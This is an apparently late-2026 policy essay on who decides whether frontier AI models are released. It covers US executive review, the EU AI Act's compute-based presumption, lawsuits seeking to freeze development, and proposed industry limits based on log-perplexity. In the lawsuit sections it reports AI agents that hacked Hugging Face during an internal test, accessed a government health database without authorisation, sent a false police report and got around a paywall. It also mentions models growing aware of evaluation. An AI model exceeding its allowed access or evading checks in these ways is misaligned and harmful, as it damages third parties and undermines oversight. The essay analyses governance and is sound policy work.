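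Finally, voters can remove a president or punish his party, but they have no say over a company's board. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Still, elections give voters little control over the release of a particular model. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI did not decide how people voted outside certain local contests. Trump was not on the ballot, and voters cannot judge a test whose contents and results they have never seen.

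The secrecy also goes further than security requires. An agency could keep its test questions classified and still publish who decides, how much risk it accepts and how a company can appeal. Semafor notes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. However, it suspects that officials do not yet have a good method, rather than that they are hiding one.

They may also lack the staff to develop one. Much of the government's expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to Ball, the administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run it, then fired him within days. He adds that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the time after Mythos appeared and could not communicate with other agencies. The centre has since changed its name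 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects Congress to ask how changes in the centre's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

Political favour could also influence these decisions. The Pentagon had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since the start of the year over limits the company wanted in its government contracts, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to stop the armed forces from using its products. In June another department suspended Anthropic's new models. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the suspension, and the similar request to OpenAI suggests that it didn't. But the government gave Anthropic an order and only made a request to OpenAI, and without a published standard outsiders can't check whether differences between the models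 justified this.

A company's standing with the president can help or hurt it. People with direct access to him ran the campaign that delayed the June order. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump personally lobbied the board of Nvidia, a signatory of the Accord, before the board reinstated the company's chief executive.

Whoever controls releases also decides who benefits from the most capable systems. Under the June order, officials help choose which organisations get a model early and do not have to explain their choices. Ball thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a narrow group has access, because that group would probably consist of people and institutions that are already powerful, including the federal government. The government is also not a neutral reviewer, because early access could be valuable for its own offensive cyber operations, as Semafor points out.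 The agency that judges whether a model is too dangerous for others may want to use it itself.

### Licences, auditors and the new Congress

The main proposals for replacing this arrangement differ over who tests a model and who can refuse it. One would regulate AI the way the FDA regulates medicines. A drug company has to run clinical trials under the FDA's rules and cannot sell a medicine until the agency approves it. A similar system for AI would put the burden of proof on developers and give a public body a clear power to refuse a model. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, supports an independent technical agency with similar enforcement powers, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

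Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, rejects this approach. He doubts that one agency could deal with every risk from a technology that people use for almost everything. He also expects both the industry and its opponents to put the agency under political pressure, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power in one place. Licensing also lacks a clear test to rely on, whereas a drug trial tests one product for a stated disease against an outcome agreed on beforehand, such as survival after five years. A general model has no fixed list of uses, so an agency that had to certify it as "safe" would have no standard to apply, like the officials who suspended Fable 5. The agency would do better with a narrower task, such as deciding whether safeguards against cyberattacks meet a stated level.

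Ball prefers private verifiers. Under his plan, the federal government would require companies to be open about the most serious risks, and it would pay CAISI and other agencies to test for dangers to national security. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would inspect developers, much as auditors do, to check their claims about safeguards, and could also answer officials' questions. His plan would draw on expertise that the government lacks, and several verifiers would be harder to capture than one agency.

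But an auditor who confirms that a company has described its safeguards accurately has not shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under a purely private system, the company would decide that. Each company also hires its own auditor under the Accord, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client. Hatheway instead favours a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with stable funding from governments and philanthropists. The institutes would test models before and after release and publish the results. She notes that even METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with, and that developers often refuse full access to groups they have no relationship with.

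Combining the two systems looks more promising than using either alone. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before release and mandatory reporting of incidents, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Government would publicly set the standard a model must meet, and outsiders would do the testing. This would work best if a public body also assigned the auditors and could block a model that failed. In June, Anthropic itself called for a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

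None of this was law in early December. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. According to National Law Review, hearings and narrower measures are more likely unless there is a major accident.

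Democrats take control of Congress in January and will be able to demand documents and testimony. Passing a law will be harder. They need 60 Senate votes, and therefore at least four Republicans, to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. Overriding a presidential veto requires two thirds of each house, or about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes in favour. Trump has recently said that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and in February the White House helped to stop a Republican's AI safety bill in Utah, calling the bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Hashim still thinks the scale of the defeat could persuade Trump to sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier.

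## Law decides: the EU AI Act and the lawsuits to freeze development

Courts and regulators often have to decide a case before anyone has established the facts. Legislators prepare for this by assigning the burden of proof to one side, which loses if the evidence is inconclusive. They can also create a presumption, which means courts and regulators treat something as true until someone shows otherwise. For example, many legal systems presume that a person missing for years is dead, so the family can settle the estate without a body.

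The European Union adopted a presumption of this kind for advanced AI in 2024. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, but nonprofits and state attorneys general have asked judges to restrict AI developers under much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

### A presumption based on computing power

The EU's AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or rights. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the legislators added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

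The provider, usually the company that developed the model, has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing this line or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception because specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments not well enough supported, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also classify a model below the line, for example because of its benchmark scores or the number of businesses that use it, but then it has to show that the model belongs in the class.

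METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave no robust measurement of its capabilities, so a regulator who had to prove them could lose for lack of evidence. Above the EU AI Act's threshold, the same uncertainty counts against the provider.

Computing power is a convenient stand-in for danger because a developer has to plan and pay for it before training begins. For a standard language model, the number of calculations is roughly

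C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the numerical values in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it takes about 1.02 × 10^25, and the burden moves to the provider. More computing also lowers a model's log-perplexity in a fairly predictable way, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general. A model cannot cheat on this measure as it can on a test, although regulators still depend on the developer to report the figure honestly.

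However, the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 calculations in 2024 would need only about 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, an eighth of the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or improve a finished model by giving it tools and letting it compute for longer before answering. A specialised biology model might be dangerous after very little training. A developer can also use 10^25 calculations to train a mediocre, harmless model.

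The Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can change the threshold and classify smaller models. But "high-impact" is defined relative to the most advanced models. As those improve, the provider of an older model could argue that it no longer belongs in the class, even though it still has all the capabilities that once made it worrying. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to scrutinize first, but a poor way to decide which ones people may use.

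### Who defines acceptable risk

A provider whose model stays in the class has to test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It doesn't need the Commission's permission to sell the model.

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

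The Code's safety chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer sets measurable risk tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer has to leave a safety margin because its tests may understate the danger. Under the Code, it should continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

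This meets part of Adrian Kent's complaint about the colliders, because a developer has to commit to a standard and justify it to a public body. But the Code doesn't set the limit. One company could set its limit at expert-level help with known pathogens and another at help with new ones, and both could comply if the Commission accepted their reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause. As a signatory it still accepts that it should not proceed when a risk is unacceptable, though it also writes the first definition of "unacceptable".

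### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can have the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

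The burden of proof therefore changes hands several times under the Act and the Code:

| Question | Who has to make the case | What happens if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Should a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations escape the systemic-risk duties? | The provider | The duties apply |
| Should a model below the line have those duties? | The Commission | They do not apply |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The provider, using criteria it has justified | A signatory of the Code should not proceed |
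| Should the model leave the market? | The Commission | It stays on sale |

The EU thus presumes that the largest models deserve scrutiny, but not that they are too dangerous to sell. If nobody can establish how dangerous a model is, its provider has to keep testing, reporting and reducing risk while customers use it. This is stricter than the voluntary American review, but much looser than the rules for medicines.

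It is uncertain whether these powers apply while a model is still being developed. The EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Euronews. Such a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since the breach of Hugging Face happened during an internal test. But a provider's duty to assess systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development. If the exemption prevails, the EU will have little authority over the stage at which some of the most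 serious incidents of 2026 occurred.

### Illinois and the annual audit

From 2028, Illinois will require developers of frontier models to have their safety practices independently audited every year under SB 315. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes the bill as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor will check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, whereas California and New York rely on developers to report on themselves.

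An auditor can answer that question with existing evidence. If a developer has promised to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools, the auditor can look for runs it missed. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps of this kind before July. The audit also happens every year, even if no official suspects a problem. But a company that promises little will pass easily, and, as with the auditors in Ball's plan, somebody else still has to judge the remaining risk. The EU's system goes further, because the Commission can reject a developer's reasoning and act against the model.

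A lawsuit over training data could weaken laws of this kind. Elon Musk's AI company is challenging a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, which it says violates its First Amendment right to free speech. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that an appeals court ruling could undermine transparency laws in general. Illinois might be able to defend a confidential audit more easily than a duty to publish, but a confidential audit would give the public less information.

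### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX asked a court in San Francisco to go much further than either law. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

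California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It lets a plaintiff "borrow" a violation of another law and attack it as unfair competition. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits object to five practices:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that is about as capable as people at most mental tasks)
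- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that these practices create a public nuisance, a legal category covering interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. Courts have long applied it to polluting factories, for example. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits apply it to both past incidents and possible future harm.

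The claim about hacking is the easiest to support because it concerns events that have already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the July breach and four other incidents. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, so the parties may agree on much of what happened there. They are unlikely to agree that it was unlawful, or that it counts as "deploying" a system when the agents were taking an internal test. Preventing future incidents also may not require ending all work on better models.

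To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This argument is plausible in California, whose Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it spends resources countering a practice that threatens its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

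News reports differ on how much the requested order would cover. Hindustan Times reports that it would bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while Swenson describes a ban on developing or deploying new models. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* describes a narrower order, covering certain cutting-edge models and systems that improve themselves without human oversight. This matters because the widest version could stop work on a safer successor to a model already in use.

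It is also unclear when a freeze would end. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund wants it to last until the technology is "under control" and Americans have a say in its future. Nobody has a test for whether the technology is under control, so the freeze could amount to a ban.

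No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and Bot Mutiny found no reported ruling.

### The executives' own words

The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. A plaintiff can normally use an opponent's own statements as evidence, and judges have good reason to take seriously admissions that hurt the speaker. But the statements in this case vary widely in quality.

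The weakest evidence is probably the best known. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a man who had earlier sued to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii quotes a longer version that includes "sort of" and concedes that Altman was probably joking. Dario Amodei was serious when he estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but his estimate covers the future of AI as a whole. He did not say how much of that risk would come from his company's next model or how much a court order would remove.

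Anthropic's share-listing documents are better evidence. According to the complaint, the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. Companies have a legal reason to be accurate in such documents, but they also have a reason to list every conceivable danger so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding one. The warning supports a claim about how large the harm could be, but it is almost no evidence of how likely that harm is.

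If judges treated every public estimate of danger as an admission of wrongdoing, executives would keep their estimates to themselves, and the public would know less. A court can reduce this problem by giving more weight to incident reports, internal tests and safety documents than to interviews.

### Florida and eight other states

The Florida Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The case began as ordinary consumer protection, including claims that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and collected children's data without their parents' oversight. On 28 September he went much further and asked the judge for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT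 development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports. The order would also stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting its safety.

Uthmeier also cited insiders' warnings, some more specific than those in the San Francisco complaint. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, he quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board. Christiano sees "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon and thinks OpenAI is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

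Uthmeier's brief, as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, describes this as a rare case in which the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the injunction against them. That overstates their position. OpenAI has called for industry-wide rules, and its spokesperson repeated that call in response to the motion. A company can consistently support limits on development across the industry while opposing a limit that applies only to itself.

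Three days before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models. Courts are often wary of treating a voluntary pause as the end of a dispute, because the defendant can start again. OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and Florida wants somebody else to make that decision while the case continues. The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times.

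Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their attorneys general are seven Republicans and one Democrat. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that most of the allegations concern harm to young and vulnerable users, but Idaho's complaint also mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and had found nothing else close to the July incident.

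Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the states have not proved their allegations in court. Among other things, they want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Such an order would put the burden of proof on OpenAI and set a standard that nobody currently knows how to meet. If a court granted it and interpreted "ensure" strictly, the court would in effect prohibit such models without having found them dangerous.

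The cases may change OpenAI's conduct without any such ruling. In August, Meta settled claims about social media and children for $18 billion and agreed to add safety measures to its platforms. OpenAI could agree to outside testing or limits on internal agents as part of a settlement, if it preferred those to the risk of a trial.

### What a judge has to weigh

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. To get a permanent one, plaintiffs have to prove that the defendant broke the law. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is going on, so the judge has to predict who will win. California judges weigh the plaintiffs' chance of winning against the harm each side could suffer in the meantime. A stronger showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other, but no amount of potential harm is enough if the plaintiffs have no possibility of winning.

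Judge Richard Posner expressed a similar idea as a formula in a 1986 case between two medical companies. A court should grant the preliminary injunction if

P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win, H_p is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff without the order, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant with it. This is the same reasoning as the threshold for releasing a model, except that P is the chance of being right about the law, not the chance of a disaster. The chance of a disaster enters through H_p.

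Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as freezing development during the case, and the plaintiffs have a 30% chance of winning. If the order would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would prevent ten times as much expected harm as the freeze would cause. The left side of the formula is then 3 and the right side 0.7, so the judge should grant the order. If it would lower the probability by only a tenth of a point, the left side falls to 0.3 and the judge should refuse. Nobody can measure the risk from a frontier model precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

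Courts rarely weigh small probabilities this way. In a 2008 case about naval sonar exercises that might injure whales, the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in federal court have to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Under a strict reading of that rule, a plaintiff who proved a 5% chance of human extinction would fail the test. The nonprofits sued in a state court, where the test is more flexible. Florida argues that its attorney general needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, by showing that he is likely to win the case. He then might not have to prove separately how large the danger is.

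### What the collider cases offer

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who feared that the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the project until American officials had carried out an environmental review. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It held that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, and that the officials' failure to carry out a review would not cause the destruction he feared.

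The German Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year. It held that general distrust of physical laws was not enough, and that the complainant had to describe how the experiments could destroy the Earth, even though the threatened harm was so large. This is a sensible minimum, because without it anyone could stop any activity by naming a large enough disaster.

None of these judges decided whether the collider was safe. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked what a judge should do if a suit reached that question. The physics was too difficult for a court to check, and most of the experts who could explain it worked in a field that wanted the collider to run. Multiplying probabilities by losses did not help much, because almost any risk looks intolerable if the loss of humanity counts as infinite.

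Johnson proposed that judges examine the circumstances around the science that they can understand. They can ask how often the theory behind a safety argument has changed, how easily someone could have made a mistake, and whether the people who assessed the danger had a stake in the answer or worked in a group that discouraged doubt. For example, CERN's 2003 review relied on the theory that tiny black holes would evaporate, and only its 2008 review fully addressed the possibility that they would not. A judge could notice that change without being able to check either calculation. Judges cannot calculate a probability from these questions, but they can use them to decide how much to trust someone else's estimate.

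The AI plaintiffs are in a stronger position than Wagner was. They can cite actual incidents, the defendants control the work they want to stop, and some of the defendants' own leaders think the danger is real. Johnson's questions also have fairly clear answers here. OpenAI and Anthropic both had gaps in their safety checks in 2026, and both earn money from the models they assess. These are reasons to distrust a company's assurance that its next model is safe, but they don't show that the model will cause a catastrophe. A judge who distrusts the defendants still has to decide what the plaintiffs have proved.

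### Competence, jurisdiction and rivals

Lawyers are sceptical that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, as the "Not So Fast" in the title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests. One objection is that a judge lacks the staff and expertise to supervise an industry. Californian courts can decline to hear an unfair-competition case if it would require them to act as a regulatory agency or settle complex economic policy, and ordering a freeze on frontier AI would come close to requiring both.

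The plaintiffs can answer that no agency is doing the job, and that judges regularly decide difficult technical cases with the help of experts. A court could also avoid most of the science by issuing a narrower order, such as one that forbids tests of hacking ability on systems connected to the internet, or one that requires an outside inspector to approve the isolation of each test. A judge can more easily tell whether a company has obeyed such an order than whether a model is "under control". Florida's request for third-party approval partly follows this approach, although the third party would still need a standard for giving or refusing approval. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that the plaintiffs in a 2023 class action asked for something similar, an independent council to approve uses of OpenAI's products.

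Jurisdiction is a bigger problem for Florida than for the nonprofits. OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). But the provision Florida relies on allows orders "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order could bind model development elsewhere. A Florida judge can much more easily control what OpenAI sells to Floridians. Four of the five developers in the San Francisco case have their headquarters in California, so a court there would have a stronger claim to control their work.

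President Trump also opposes separate state rules. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to work with Congress towards a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, but Congress could, and the companies may ask judges to wait for Congress to act.

Finally, an order binds only the companies in court. Chinese developers, and American ones that nobody has sued, could keep working and might catch up. This lowers H_p in the formula, because the order prevents less of the danger. If the five defendants were responsible for three quarters of the risk and other developers then replaced half of that share, the order would remove only 37.5% of the total.

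A court order can prevent a company's own models from breaking into somebody's computers, whatever its rivals do. If an order covered five leading developers at once, each would also not have to fear that the other four would overtake it. They cannot easily achieve this by private agreement. In September, lawyers for a group of subscribers brought an antitrust case accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Companies have a much better defence against that accusation if they slow down because a judge has ordered each of them to.

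## Developers decide together: common limits on model development

While the lawsuits are pending, each developer still decides for itself how far to develop its models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both argued that developers should agree on limits instead. The usual reason given for such an agreement is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. But separate decisions would be risky even without competition, and even if every company were careful.

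### The most optimistic developer decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each member judges separately whether it is wise. The outcome then depends on the judgement of the most optimistic member, who is more likely than the others to be mistaken.

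Nuclear physicists faced a version of this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues to keep secret how many neutrons uranium releases when it splits, because the number would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the physicists in New York who had withheld their results then published too.

Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. If they had agreed to follow the majority, the model would be released only if three or more made the same mistake, which happens less than 1% of the time.

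Giving each developer a veto makes a disaster even less likely, but it raises the chance that a harmless model is blocked. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless model dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

| Rule | A dangerous model goes ahead | A harmless model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
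| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one developer can block | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on the stakes and on how common dangerous models are. If half of all such models were dangerous, a veto would have a lower expected loss than a majority vote once the harm from a dangerous model exceeded about 47 times the benefit of a harmless one. If only one in 100 were dangerous, the harm would have to exceed about 4,600 times the benefit.

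These figures hold only if the developers' mistakes are independent, which is unrealistic. Developers use similar tests and monitoring methods, and some hire the same outside evaluators. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five miss the danger together because no test they share can detect it, and that the rest of each developer's 10% error rate is independent. A majority vote then lets the dangerous model through about 5% of the time, six times as often as before, and a veto hardly improves on that. Five companies that all earn money from releases will also tend to err toward release, and counting their votes does not remove that bias. A group decision therefore protects best when some of those deciding use different tests and have nothing to gain from a release.

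Bostrom and his co-authors also proposed a remedy that requires no vote. Under it, a member who alone thinks a step is safe should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it isn't, and usually hold back. This is hard for AI developers to follow, because a company often doesn't know whether its rivals have held back a model or haven't built one yet. A public limit would remove that uncertainty.

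### From a call to slow down to a number

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can put pressure on a company, but only its leaders can make commitments on its behalf. On 12 September, one such leader, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate.

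Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps, summarised in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Each company would first give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits, with government involvement where necessary. The last and hardest step would be coordinating with authoritarian governments.

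According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, though not all endorsed the same thing. Altman promised to match the first step. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would leave the most dangerous models running inside the companies. Anthropic, which had dropped its own promise to pause in February, told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi points out. This shows that the essay committed Anthropic to little beyond the first step.

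Anyone who wants developers to slow down together has to say what they should measure. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They could then move on to the next limit.

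### What log-perplexity measures

Before a developer teaches a model to hold conversations or carry out tasks, it trains a base model to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure how well it has gone, the developer gives the base model text that was not in its training data and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

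L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.92, so L is about 1.00. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Perplexity itself is e^L, here about 2.7, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

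OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The percentages in the table are e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
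| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The improvement in prediction looks small compared with the change in what the models can do. Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, and current alignment checks to work less well.

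That range may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a surge of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

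A nine-month trend is a weak basis for a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. thezvi doubts that the bend is an artefact but relays another concern, that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change it made after GPT-4 in how it splits text into tokens. If the new method produces fewer and longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so earlier progress could look slower than it was. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it would not explain why the line became steeper two years after the change.

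### Limiting a model before anyone knows what it can do

A capability threshold works only if somebody has thought of the dangerous ability and built a test for it. Companies can write thresholds for help with biological weapons because people already know roughly what such help would look like. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

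Developers can set a limit on log-perplexity without making that prediction. A large enough improvement in the base model is then a reason for caution, whatever it turns out to make possible. Developers can also measure log-perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop before they cross the limit. By contrast, PYMNTS notes that they often learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

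The EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations has the same advantage, but log-perplexity, unlike a count of calculations, also reflects gains in efficiency. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, therefore considers log-perplexity a much better basis for pacing development than computing power alone.

The argument depends on a link between prediction and capability, and the evidence for that link comes mostly from one company's models. Prediction and capability have both improved over time, but so have the developers' other methods, which may have contributed to the jump in mathematics at 0.76. thezvi accepts that prediction and capability go together but questions how much of the jump came from better prediction. If the link is weak, a limit at 0.70 could stop harmless models or take effect only after models had become dangerous.

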